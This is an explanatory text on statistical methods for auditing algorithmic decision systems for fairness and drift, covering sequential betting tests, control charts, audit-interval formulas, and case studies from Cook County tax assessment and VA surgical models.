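Collecting a large enough sample can take many months when a subgroup is small. Suppose a lender gets 2,000 applications a month and 4 percent of them, or 80, come from members of a minority. Collecting the 1,530 minority applications needed would take 19 months. The auditor can shorten this by using all the majority's applications, which gives a very precise estimate of the majority's rate and cuts the number of minority applications needed to about 810, but collecting those still takes ten months.

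With one month's data, the auditor would have only about a 14 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The gap would have to be about 16 points for the chance of detection to reach 80 percent. Readers would therefore learn very little about how the lender treats this minority from a monthly report of "no significant difference." The report would be more informative if it also included the smallest gap the audit could reliably have found.

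### The cost of looking again

Repeating an audit makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests a fresh batch of cases every month at the 5 percent level, and the system never drifts, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. An auditor who checks ten groups every month runs 120 tests a year and should expect about six false alarms. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that daily checks at this level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year.

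Pooling all the data so far, instead of testing each month separately, reduces false alarms, but the chance of at least one still grows with every test. Medical researchers met this problem decades ago because they wanted to stop a trial as soon as one treatment looked better. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, from 1978, gives the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers repeatedly test accumulating data at the 5 percent level. It is 14 percent after five tests, 19 percent after ten and 37 percent after a hundred, and it approaches 100 percent if they keep testing indefinitely.

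A fixed alarm threshold can also produce false alarms, because small batches vary more by chance than large ones. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without any drift. The population stability index, a common measure of change in a system's inputs, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, but on an average of 1.6 days with 200.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent among all the planned tests. With twelve monthly tests, the threshold for each is 5 ÷ 12, or about 0.42 percent. The chance of any false alarm during the year is then at most 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent.

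The stricter significance level delays detection. It raises the first z in the formula from 1.96 to 2.87, so the auditor needs about 2,680 cases per group for 80 percent power. With only 1,530 per group each month, the chance of detecting a 5-point gap in any one month falls from 80 to 47 percent, and the average number of monthly audits needed to find it rises from 1.25 to 2.1. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms in the simulation, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without it.

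The auditor also must know in advance how many tests there will be. For an audit with no end date, they could give half of the 5 percent to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on, but the tenth test would then get only about 0.005 percent and would miss almost all real drift.

### Cumulative-sum charts

Factories have long used control charts to watch for changes in production. One version, the cumulative-sum chart, suits small, persistent changes because it adds up small excesses that would be unremarkable one at a time. The operator measures how many standard deviations each observation lies above its target and subtracts an allowance k for ordinary scatter. They add the result to a running total, which they never let fall below zero, and investigate if the total passes a threshold h. A second chart tracks downward changes in the same way.

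Suppose k is 0.5 and the first three observations are 1.3, 0.2 and 1.6 standard deviations above target. The total goes to 0.8, then 0.5, then 1.6. If the true average has risen by one standard deviation, the total grows by about 0.5 per observation and passes a threshold of 5 after roughly ten. With these settings, a stable process produces a false alarm about once every 465 observations, according to the online textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. For daily observations, that is about once every fifteen months. *Online Meta-Recommendation of CUSUM Hyperparameters for Enhanced Drift Detection* explains that the last time the total stood at zero is an estimate of when the change began.

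Operators can adjust the chart for changes in who is using the system. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes charts for software that reads chest X-rays. These charts are adjusted for patients' age and sex so that an older group of patients is less likely to be mistaken for a fault in the software.

A cumulative-sum chart will eventually raise a false alarm. An operator monitoring their own system can accept an occasional one because they only have to investigate it, but an auditor who might publicly accuse a firm of discrimination needs a limit on the chance of ever doing so wrongly.

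### Testing by betting

With a sequential test, the auditor can look at the results after every case and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below a chosen level α. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a sequential test for comparing how a system treats two groups, and describes it as a game in which a sceptic bets that the system is unfair.

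The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1. At each step the auditor takes one case from group A and one from group B. Before seeing the system's outputs, the sceptic chooses a bet λ, which is positive if they think group A does better and negative if they think group B does. The auditor then updates the sceptic's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (output for A − output for B)]

If the outputs are approvals (1) and refusals (0), the difference is +1, 0 or −1. Here are four steps with λ fixed at 0.2:

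| Pair | Case from A | Case from B | Difference | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | +1 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 0 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Approved | Refused | +1 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Refused | Approved | −1 | 0.8 | 1.15 |

The auditor rejects the hypothesis that the system is fair when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5 percent false-alarm limit. A wealth of 1.44 is almost no evidence against fairness. Even if every pair favoured group A, reaching 20 with this bet would take 17 pairs.

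The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which applies to a gambler who can never go into debt and plays only games that don't favour them. The chance of their wealth ever reaching a given multiple of the starting amount is at most one divided by that multiple. For example, suppose 1,000 such gamblers start with $1 each and stop if they reach $20. If more than 50 of them were expected to reach $20, their combined expected wealth would exceed the $1,000 they started with, which is impossible in games that don't favour them. When a system is fair in the sense under test, the average difference between the groups being compared is zero, so the sceptic is also playing games that don't favour them. Their chance of ever reaching 20 times their starting amount is therefore at most 5 percent, no matter how often the auditor looks.

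The size of the bet, λ, affects how quickly the auditor finds a real gap. If the approval rates are 60 and 55 percent, the difference is +1 in 27 percent of pairs and −1 in 22 percent. With λ at 0.1, wealth typically reaches 20 after roughly 1,200 pairs. With λ at 0.2, it hardly grows at all, because the losses cancel out almost all the gains. Since the auditor doesn't know the gap in advance, Chugg and colleagues use a procedure that starts λ at zero and adjusts it after each pair based on the results so far, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5.

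The sequential test will provably detect any constant gap eventually. The expected number of pairs it needs grows roughly with one over the square of the gap, as in the fixed-size formula, so the auditor still needs data from small groups. But the auditor doesn't have to guess the size of the gap beforehand and can stop early if the gap is large.

An auditor who runs out of budget can make one final check by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and rejecting if wealth is at least that number divided by α. With α = 0.05, a wealth of 10 would lead to rejection half the time. This is statistically valid, but a regulator might struggle to defend a finding that depended on a random draw.

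### How well betting works

Chugg and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In the first, a model predicted credit default, and its average output differed by 0.034 between people with and without a university education. In the second, a model used US census data to predict who had public health insurance, and its average output differed by 0.09 between people with and without eyesight problems. Both gaps are among people with the same actual outcome. To measure false alarms, the researchers made a fair version of each model by adding the gap to the predictions for the lower group.

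Experiments compared betting with two versions of an ordinary test run on successive batches, repeating each test 300 times at each setting. The uncorrected version found the unfair model faster than betting in a few cases, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50 percent. The corrected version mostly kept false alarms down but took longer than betting to find the unfair model. Betting stayed within its false-alarm limit throughout and was almost always the fastest test at any given false-alarm rate.

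They also simulated drift by running a fair model on the census data for 400 steps and then replacing it with the unfair one. The betting method again did better than the corrected batch test, whose false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded 10 percent, the highest limit they had set.

The third dataset was synthetic health insurance data, on which a model predicted an average risk of 0.235 for men and 0.174 for women. The researchers sampled unevenly across four US regions, in one case taking 70 percent from the southwest, and reweighted the cases to compensate. The test took longer with these samples but still found the gap sooner than the corrected batch test did with an even sample.

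The corrected batch test was a weak comparison for betting because it used the halving scheme, which leaves almost none of the allowed false-alarm rate for later batches. Chugg and colleagues also chose not to compare betting with other sequential tests. Their experiments are good evidence against repeating an ordinary test without correction, but they don't show that betting is the best alternative.

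The later paper *Who Drifted* (2026) makes some of the missing comparisons, using systems in which one language model grades the output of another. An uncorrected test on a rolling window of recent data raised false alarms on 75 percent of drift-free streams in one dataset and 67 percent in another, while a betting test did so on 3 percent. The betting test detected 83 to 100 percent of real changes, depending on the dataset and type of change.

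Farran applied betting to calibration. For each case, the monitor records where the outcome fell within the model's predicted range, for example at the 90th percentile. As long as calibration is stable, each new position is equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones, and the monitor bets against this. Farran ran the monitor and seven standard drift detectors, on their default settings, on 10,000 synthetic streams, each with a change halfway through.

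Four of the seven detectors raised false alarms on more than 90 percent of streams, compared with 3.8 percent for the betting monitor. The monitor took an average of 77 observations to detect a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread. However, a standard detector called ADWIN did better on every measure, with 0.9 percent false alarms and delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations. Farran replies, correctly, that ADWIN has no guarantee for longer streams, but an auditor who plans to watch a system for a limited time might reasonably prefer it.

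Farran's monitor detects only changes, so a model that has always been badly calibrated would not trigger it, but an improvement might. It also requires the outcome of each case, which can take years to learn for a loan.

Farran found that a long stable history makes a betting monitor slower to learn a new pattern, and may even stop it from raising an alarm. The guarantee that Chugg and colleagues give for drift is weaker than it looks, because it ignores constant factors and their proof allows the delay after a change to be as long as the stable period before it, though this is an upper limit and not a typical delay. An auditor could reset wealth to 1 every year, but each year would then carry its own 5 percent chance of a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions a related family of methods, called e-detectors, designed to find when something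 changed.

### Many groups at once

An auditor usually has to watch several groups, regions or products at once. They can run a separate betting game for each, but then need a rule for combining the results. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) compared four such rules in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*. The Bonferroni rule raises an alarm when the wealth in any one game reaches the number of games divided by α. The other three rules use the average of all the wealths, their product, or a "balanced" figure halfway between the two, and raise an alarm when that figure reaches 1/α.

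Here is how they would work with ten games and α at 5 percent:

| Rule | Alarm at | All ten games at 3 | One game at 500, nine at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni (highest wealth) | 200 | 3: no alarm | 500: alarm |
| Average | 20 | 3: no alarm | 50: alarm |
| Product | 20 | 59,049: alarm | 0.98: no alarm |
| Balanced | 20 | 29,526: alarm | 26: alarm |

The product works well when there is a little evidence in every group, but badly when only one group has a problem, because losses in the other groups' games cancel the gain from that one. The balanced rule handles both situations with a small loss in performance.

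Experiments with 250 simulated streams confirmed this. When 75 percent of the streams had a problem, the product and balanced rules raised an alarm within about 50 steps, well before the other two rules. When 30 percent had one, all four rules took about the same time. When only a few streams had a problem, the product rule had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps, but the balanced rule did almost as well as the best of the others.

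Bharti and colleagues also tested a medical image model on ten kinds of scan, eight of which had an average error of at least 0.05. The product and balanced rules raised an alarm fastest. After the researchers corrected the model's predictions on every kind except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and average rules were fastest, with the balanced rule close behind.

Multiplying wealths is safe only if the games are independent. If the same applicant counts in both a game about women and a game about people over 60, the false-alarm guarantee can fail for the product and for the balanced rule. The average and Bonferroni rules do not have this weakness. An alarm under any of these rules means only that at least one group has a problem, so the auditor still has to find out which.

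### Testing against a tolerance

Two groups will almost never have exactly the same approval rate, so a test for any difference will find one given enough cases, even if it is too small to matter. With a million cases per group, an auditor could reliably detect a gap of 0.2 percentage points.

Chugg and colleagues deal with this by testing whether the gap exceeds a tolerance. The sceptic splits their wealth between two games, one for each direction of the gap. In each game, the auditor subtracts the tolerance from the difference before multiplying by λ. This works only if λ is never negative. The published rule allows negative values, which could make the sceptic rich even when the gap is well within the tolerance, so an auditor should rule them out.

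This kind of betting can show that a system breaks the tolerance but not that it complies. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test that can show either, for an outside auditor with a limited number of queries. After each query, the auditor finds the pair of approval rates that best fits the results with a gap within the tolerance, and the pair that best fits them with a larger gap. If the pair with the larger gap makes the results 16 times as likely as the other pair does, the auditor declares a violation. If the pair within the tolerance makes them about five times as likely, the auditor declares compliance. If the queries run out before either happens, the audit is inconclusive.

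They ran each audit 20 times, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a limit of 4,000 queries. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using either 2018 census survey data from California or an older benchmark dataset called Adult. The auditor compared men with women, and saw the model's yes-or-no decisions, its probability scores, or its logits (the raw numbers from which it calculates the scores). The table gives the average number of queries and the usual verdict for one model from each dataset.

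| Dataset and measure | True gap (points) | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, everyone | 9.2 | 2,349, violation | 2,157, violation | 708, violation |
| Adult, everyone | 17.2 | 191, violation | 94, violation | 77, violation |
| California, high earners only | 2.0 | 2,711, compliant | 1,060, compliant | 3,329, inconclusive |
| Adult, high earners only | 7.5 | 2,751, inconclusive | 2,757, inconclusive | 2,512, inconclusive |

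More access often reduced the number of queries needed, but not always. Tests on scores and logits also measure something slightly different from tests on decisions, since two groups can have the same approval rate but different average scores. An auditor who found a gap in logits would still need to check the decisions before accusing anyone of breaking a rule about decisions.

The size of the true gap had a larger effect than the type of access. On the Adult dataset, an auditor who saw only decisions needed about 200 queries to find a 17-point gap, but failed to reach a verdict on a 7.5-point gap in 80 percent of runs. Across the eight decision-only audits, the test gave wrong verdicts on only one model, which was compliant but was found in violation in 10 percent of runs.

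Pitsiorlas and colleagues also compared their sequential test with one that always used the full budget. On the 7.5-point gap, the sequential test got the right answer in 20 percent of runs and the full-budget test in 100 percent. But the full-budget test could hardly have been wrong, because for that measure it used all 3,362 high earners in the data, and the researchers had calculated the true gap from the same people. A bigger concern is that the sequential test has no exact limit on false alarms. Its stopping points come from a simpler type of test, and the researchers treat them as practical thresholds, not guarantees.

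### What the auditor still has to decide

None of these methods can make up for a badly chosen measure. If a lender approves two groups at the same rate but charges one of them more interest, an auditor who tests only approval rates will not find the problem, however long the testing continues. For the lender with a perfectly calibrated score and an impact ratio of 0.75, a sequential test of calibration should correctly find no error, while a sequential test of approval rates would soon detect the gap.

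Unrepresentative data is just as damaging. The reweighting Chugg and colleagues used on the insurance data works if the auditor knows how likely each kind of case was to enter the sample, or can at least put limits on the error in an estimate of that likelihood. It can't compensate for cases that had no chance of entering, such as accounts the software skipped or applications the firm left out of the log. Chugg and colleagues warn that a poorly designed audit may certify a system as fair while hiding problems with where the data came from.

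Legislators, regulators or the parties to a contract also have to set the tolerance, because statistics can't determine how large a gap is acceptable. They should know how many cases it will take to enforce their choice. The closer the true gap is to the tolerance, the more cases an auditor needs to tell them apart. Telling a 7-point gap from a 5-point tolerance takes about six times as many cases as telling a 5-point gap from none. If a regulator sets the limit at 5 points, auditors with ordinary budgets will often be unable to tell whether a lender with a gap of 6 or 7 points has exceeded it.

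## How often must audits run to catch accidental deviation?

Once auditors have a measure and a tolerance, they need to choose the audit interval, the time between audits. Engineers worked on this problem long before anyone audited algorithms, because a standby generator can fail unnoticed until the next test. Frequent inspections cost a lot, but infrequent ones leave a failure undiscovered for longer (Kaio and Osaki, 1988). A coding error that silently switches off a service for some customers poses much the same problem.

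### The basic trade-off

Suppose faults start at random at an average rate of λ per day, and each costs h dollars a day until someone finds it. An audit costs c dollars and finds every fault present. With an audit every T days, the audits cost c/T per day. A fault is equally likely to start at any moment between two audits, so on average it runs for T/2 days and costs hT/2. Adding the two gives

cost per day = c/T + λhT/2

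A longer interval shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T* = √(2c/λh)

Suppose an audit costs $20,000, one fault starts per year on average, and a fault costs $2,000 a day. Then T* is √(2 × 20,000 × 365 ÷ 2,000), or about 85 days. The table compares this with other intervals.

| Audit interval | Audits, per year | Losses from faults, per year | Total |
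|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $1,043,000 | $7,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 30 days | $243,000 | $30,000 | $273,000 |
| 85 days | $86,000 | $85,000 | $171,000 |
| 182 days | $40,000 | $182,000 | $222,000 |
| 365 days | $20,000 | $365,000 | $385,000 |

Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25 percent. Because the best interval depends on the square roots of λ and h, an auditor would have to misjudge one of them by a factor of four to be that far off. This tolerance is useful because the rate of undetected faults is unknown.

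The cost formula is exact if several faults can run at once and each adds its own losses. Textbook models usually allow only one fault at a time, so the formula is then an approximation that works when faults are rare within one interval. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter, derives the square-root rule as this kind of approximation. For the example, its exact equations give an audit interval of 82 days if the auditor minimises the total cost up to the discovery of the first fault, and 93 days if they minimise the long-run cost per day.

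The square-root rule fails when audits are very expensive. Leung (2005), in *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, considers a machine that earns $1,000 a day, fails on average once every 100 days and costs $5,000 to replace. If an inspection costs $100, the rule gives an interval of 4.6 days between inspections, close to the exact answer of 4.7. If an inspection costs $90,000, the rule gives 138 days, but the exact answer is 468.

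It is harder to decide whose losses to count in h. Betterment's two coding errors, which each lasted more than two and a half years, cost clients about $1.1 million together, or very roughly $560 a day each. With one such fault a year, a $20,000 audit would have been worth running about every 160 days, and the average fault would then have cost clients about $45,000 instead of $550,000. But if a firm expects to bear only a tenth of its clients' losses, its own best interval is about three times as long, or nearly a year and a half. This is one argument for giving a regulator or the customers a say in the schedule.

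The calculation also assumes that repairs are instant. If they take R days, every fault causes an extra hR of harm however often the audits run, so a firm with slow repairs may gain more from speeding them up than from auditing more often. And it assumes that when faults start is unrelated to the audit dates, but someone hiding a deliberate deviation could plan around those dates.

### Audits that miss faults

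Real audits miss things. Suppose each audit catches a given fault with probability q. The fault waits T/2 days on average for the first audit after it starts. Finding it takes 1/q audits on average, so it survives another 1/q − 1 intervals after that first one. The mean detection delay is therefore

T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

With q = 1 this is T/2 again, but with q = 0.2 it is four and a half whole intervals. A weak audit can therefore lose to a stronger one that runs less often. Compare a $5,000 audit that runs every 30 days and catches a fault one time in five with a $20,000 audit that runs every 90 days and catches it nine times in ten:

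| | Weak audit | Strong audit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean detection delay | 135 days | 55 days |
| Audits, per year | $61,000 | $81,000 |
| Losses from faults, per year | $270,000 | $110,000 |
| Total | $331,000 | $191,000 |

Running the weak audit more often doesn't make it the cheaper choice. Even at its best interval, about two weeks, it costs $256,000 a year. If each audit runs at its own best interval, the one with the lower value of c × (1/q − 1/2) is cheaper. By that measure, the weak audit would have to cost less than about $2,700 per run to be the cheaper choice.

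When the standard is a rate, q, the chance that one audit detects a deviation, is often low. For the lender with 80 minority applications a month, one month's data gave a 14 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap. Monthly audits of that lender would take more than six months on average to find the gap, and would raise false alarms in the meantime.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching a fault, and a test that misses a fault once may miss it every time. Researchers have solved more general versions of the problem, and *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for tests that can miss failures and take time to run. But no schedule will catch a fault that the test can't detect, so it makes sense to vary the tests between audits.

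### Does automation remove the trade-off?

If software does the checking, c can fall to almost nothing. At $50 a run, the best interval in the first example is about four days, and at $1 it is under 15 hours. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) defines continuous auditing of AI as a nearly real-time electronic system that supports auditors by continuously and automatically checking an AI system against the relevant norms and standards. Accounting researchers proposed the general idea in 1989.

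The case for continuous auditing is strongest for systems that keep learning in use, because they can change faster than human auditors can examine them. Minkkinen and colleagues add that automating the data processing can give auditors more time for questions that need judgement.

One study compared published tools and frameworks for auditing AI with six criteria for continuous auditing, such as automation and regular repetition. Few were directly suitable, and many covered only one sector or one type of problem. According to the study, continuous auditing will probably suit internal auditors better than outsiders because it needs constant access to the system. An automated auditor can also be opaque or wrong, in which case someone has to audit the auditing system. To address this, the study mainly recommends keeping the auditing system simple.

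Accountants' continuous auditing systems follow business processes such as purchase orders and invoices. Minkkinen and colleagues think these systems would need adapting for AI, but they may need less adapting for the ordinary code in many decision systems, because matching enrolled accounts with scanned accounts is very similar to matching invoices with orders.

Investigating a test's alarms can cost far more than running the test. Suppose each run has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and each alarm takes $4,000 of staff time to investigate. A $1 test then costs $201 a run on average, and the best interval rises from under 15 hours to almost nine days. If the auditor cuts false alarms to one run in a thousand, the average cost falls to $5 and the best interval to a little over a day. But a stricter threshold usually lowers q, so detection takes longer.

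Automation mostly shifts the work from running tests to investigating alarms. The exception is a test with almost no false alarms, such as a reconciliation, and there seems to be no good reason not to run one daily. But even exact comparisons can raise false alarms. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, checked whether the text behind thousands of automated security verdicts had changed since the verdicts were made. Of 781 apparent changes, 34 were false, because one program had stripped out surrounding spaces and the other had not.

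Automating audits doesn't produce more data either. A lender that gets 200 applications a month learns nothing more about its approval rates by testing them every hour.

Benbouzid and colleagues consider an even closer arrangement, in which auditors work alongside developers throughout design and deployment, and conclude that only high-risk uses could justify the cost. They also suggest a cheaper option, in which the system runs agreed tests on itself during normal operation and records the failures or summary figures for the auditor to inspect at the next audit. This helps more with the lookback problem than with the detection delay, since the record may go unread until the auditor arrives.

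### Four triggers

Full audits, in which people read code and question staff, will stay expensive, so there has to be some way to decide when to run them. There are four main options.

| Trigger | An audit starts when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A set time has passed | Ignores how fast conditions are changing |
| System change | Someone alters the code, settings or use | Misses faults that arise without a recorded change |
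| Decision count | The system has made a set number of decisions | Comes late for small groups |
| Environment | Prices, applicants or other conditions move by a set amount | Needs an outside measurement to watch |

Auditing at fixed intervals is cruder than the other approaches, but it is hard to do much better. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that for a single structural component, fixed intervals or a fixed threshold on the probability of failure cost about as little as schedules from much more intensive optimisation. This is unsurprising given the flat cost curve in the first example. Fixed-interval audits also don't depend on anyone noticing that something has happened.

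It makes sense to audit after a change because new code brings new faults. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats checking as a rate that can vary over time. If losses grow in proportion to the time a fault goes undetected, the best checking rate is proportional to the square root of the current fault rate, according to *Inspection Policies*. So if faults are nine times as likely as usual in the week after a release, an auditor should check three times as often that week.

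It is hard to decide what counts as a change. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) follows a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. The figure jumped in February 2021, and the median from then on was 136. The medical center had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients; among the original group, the figure stayed at about 22. Auditing only when the code changed would have missed this. Benbouzid and colleagues would count both deployment in a new social context and a build-up of complaints as reasons to audit again.

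They also suggest running a test after every n inputs, for example by computing a fairness measure over the last n outputs. Scheduling audits by the number of decisions makes statistical sense, because an auditor's chance of finding a gap depends on the number of cases rather than the date. Each group should be counted separately, or decisions about the majority will trigger audits long before there is enough evidence about smaller groups.

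However, a fixed n doesn't suit systems of different sizes. If every faulty decision does the same harm, h grows in proportion to the number of decisions per day. By the square-root rule, a lender with four times the volume should audit twice as often, with twice as many decisions between audits. Counting decisions can also fail when a fault makes the software skip some accounts. Those accounts stop adding to the count, so an audit of them might never come due.

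### Cook County: fairness moved while the values stood still

The best evidence for watching the environment comes from *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026), a study of property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county assesses each home's value, and the owner's tax bill depends on it. The tax is fair if homes that would sell for the same price have the same assessed value, and if cheap and expensive homes are assessed at the same fraction of their prices.

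Liu's main measure is the price slope, which measures how the logarithm of the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes with the logarithm of sale price. A slope of zero means the county assesses cheap and expensive homes at the same fraction of their sale price, and a negative slope means it over-assesses cheap homes relative to expensive ones. With a slope of −0.46, the ratio of assessed value to sale price is 27 percent lower for a home that sells for twice as much as another.

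Until 2018, the county used simple regressions for each township, then adjusted the results by hand without documenting the changes. A new assessor then introduced a machine-learning model built from many small decision trees, with more detailed data on each home and its location. Because the county reassesses a third of its territory each year, the new system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Values normally stay fixed between reassessments.

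Liu estimated the system's effect by comparing the change in slope in each area with the change over the same months in areas that were not being reassessed. This was harder for the southern suburbs because the other two areas already had the new system by 2023.

| Area | Change in price slope from the new system | Average size of error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | +0.22 | 40.0%, 28.0% |
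| Northern suburbs, 2022 | Close to zero | 17.1%, 15.9% |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | Close to zero | 26.7%, 26.7% |

In Chicago the slope had been about −0.43, so the new system removed roughly half of the unfairness. Liu estimates that it cut the assessment of a $200,000 home by about 19 percent relative to a $543,000 one, which would save the owner about $660 a year in tax if the whole adjustment went to the cheaper home. The improvement lasted for the two years that Liu followed, and appeals did not undo it. The study uses 176,567 sales but compares only three areas, which weakens the statistical evidence. However, the jump came in the same quarter as the reassessment. Liu can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effects of the new data and procedures introduced with it.

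The northern suburbs had little to correct, since their old values were already fairly accurate. In the southern suburbs, the slope was −0.46 in 2017, about as bad as Chicago's. By 2020 it had moved to −0.38, although the 2017 values were still in force and no one had changed the algorithm. Prices in cheap neighbourhoods had risen faster than elsewhere, so the fixed values became a smaller fraction of what cheap homes were worth. A home selling for twice as much as another had been assessed at a 27 percent smaller fraction of its price in 2017, and by 2020 the difference was 23 percent.

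The drift is clearer in neighbourhood averages, where the slope went from −0.23 to −0.05 over the same three years. Part of the overall slope comes from chance. A home that happens to sell for an unusually high price will look under-assessed even if its assessment was perfect, and one that happens to sell for an unusually low price will look over-assessed. An auditor should therefore not expect the overall slope to reach zero, and might do better to watch the neighbourhood averages.

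The market kept moving in the same direction until 2022, so the new algorithm had less unfairness to remove when it arrived. Prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods, which had risen 24 percent in 2021 and 19 percent in 2022, then rose only 4 percent in 2023, less than in the most expensive neighbourhoods. The algorithm had valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached, and the new values were too high where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, where prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, the same algorithm set values that were too low. Liu is less sure why the 2023 values were no more accurate overall, and offers tests on reconstructed models as a plausible explanation.

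An auditor who looked only at Chicago would have concluded that the algorithm made assessments much fairer, and one who looked only at the southern suburbs would have seen no benefit, but both results would have partly reflected the housing market.

Liu concludes that changes in the market, rather than fixed dates, should determine when fairness audits run. The laws and court orders that Liu reviews mostly tie audits to dates or to changes in the system. The county could instead use sales records to calculate the ratio of assessed value to price for each part of the market, and start a full audit when the ratios diverge. Liu notes that nobody has shown this to work better than auditing on fixed dates.

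The Cook County evidence is stronger against auditing only after a new algorithm or a reassessment than against auditing on a fixed schedule. Audits triggered only by those events would have missed the whole movement from −0.46 to −0.38. An annual audit that compared assessments with recent sales would probably have detected the movement, because it took three years. Audits triggered by market changes would be more useful in a sudden boom or crash. Liu cites Detroit, where assessments shifted sharply against owners of cheap homes as prices fell faster than assessed values.

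Finding the drift wouldn't have corrected it, either. If values stay fixed until the next reassessment, an earlier audit helps owners only if it can lead to an earlier reassessment or to adjusted bills in the meantime. Liu therefore wants accountability to cover both the algorithm and the policy for updating its values.

### Fairness drift in hospitals

Davis and colleagues defined "fairness drift" in 2022 as a model's performance drifting by different amounts in different groups, though Liu credits the term to a 2025 medical paper. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured it in 1,739,666 surgical cases from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on cases from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the models every quarter from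 2014 to 2023, comparing women with men and Black patients with white patients.

Each model ran in two versions, one left as it was in 2013 and one with a drift detector that monitored its calibration across all patients. The second version was recalibrated when the detector raised an alarm and a further test supported an update. Over ten years, the mortality model was recalibrated twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. Eight of these twelve recalibrations fell in 2014 or 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and none came after 2020. It would have been hard to design a fixed schedule that matched this timing.

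When the models were not updated, the accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. Recalibration brought the gap close to its starting size for readmission, reduced the widening for mortality and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating it improved accuracy for both groups, but the new gap remained.

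Sometimes an update widened the gap between groups. The original pneumonia model's calibration had deteriorated for men but stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration helped men more, as expected given that women were only 9 percent of the cases, and the gap reopened. The update was arguably good, since nobody benefits from equally poor predictions, but an auditor who looked only at the gap would have called it a failure.

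The study was exploratory and made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so individual trends deserve some caution. The main difficulty it raises for timing audits is that an alarm based on all patients together can fail to go off while a small group's results get worse. An environmental trigger needs to monitor the groups that the audit is meant to protect. It also seems wise to run a new fairness check for every update, including updates meant to correct drift.

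### Why not audit only what drifts most?

A firm or regulator with many systems might save money by re-auditing the ones that have changed most in the past. Bharti tested this idea on the public registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents find and use outside tools. Each entry has a description of up to 100 characters, which security scanners read. In data covering 19,099 entries over 89 days, re-auditing the 5 percent of entries whose descriptions had changed most would have caught only about 20 percent of the existing entries whose descriptions changed later, and about 10 percent of all changed descriptions. The most active 5 percent of entries did account for 61 percent of all changes to entries, but only one entry in twenty had any earlier description change, and around half of the later description changes were in entries too new to have a history. Bharti recommends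 rechecking each description as soon as it changes, about 39 a day, and regularly sweeping the whole registry, which would take about 2,700 checks a day for a weekly sweep or 630 for a monthly one. The study covers only the descriptions, and a tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same.

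## Should audits be scheduled or unannounced when deviation may be deliberate?

The square-root rule for audit intervals suits coding errors, which occur regardless of the audit schedule. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, point out that the classic models of machine maintenance, and similar models that accountants use to time audits, are non-strategic, meaning that nobody in them reacts to the schedule. Someone who profits from a deviation will react. Suppose a lender's sales manager earns more when the software approves weak loans, and knows that the auditor comes every March 1. The manager has a much stronger reason to behave well in late February than in April.

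### Good behaviour on inspection days

Air pollution provides good evidence of this. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors ran only every sixth day. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare those days with the other five, and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference was larger in high-pollution periods, when a city was at more risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

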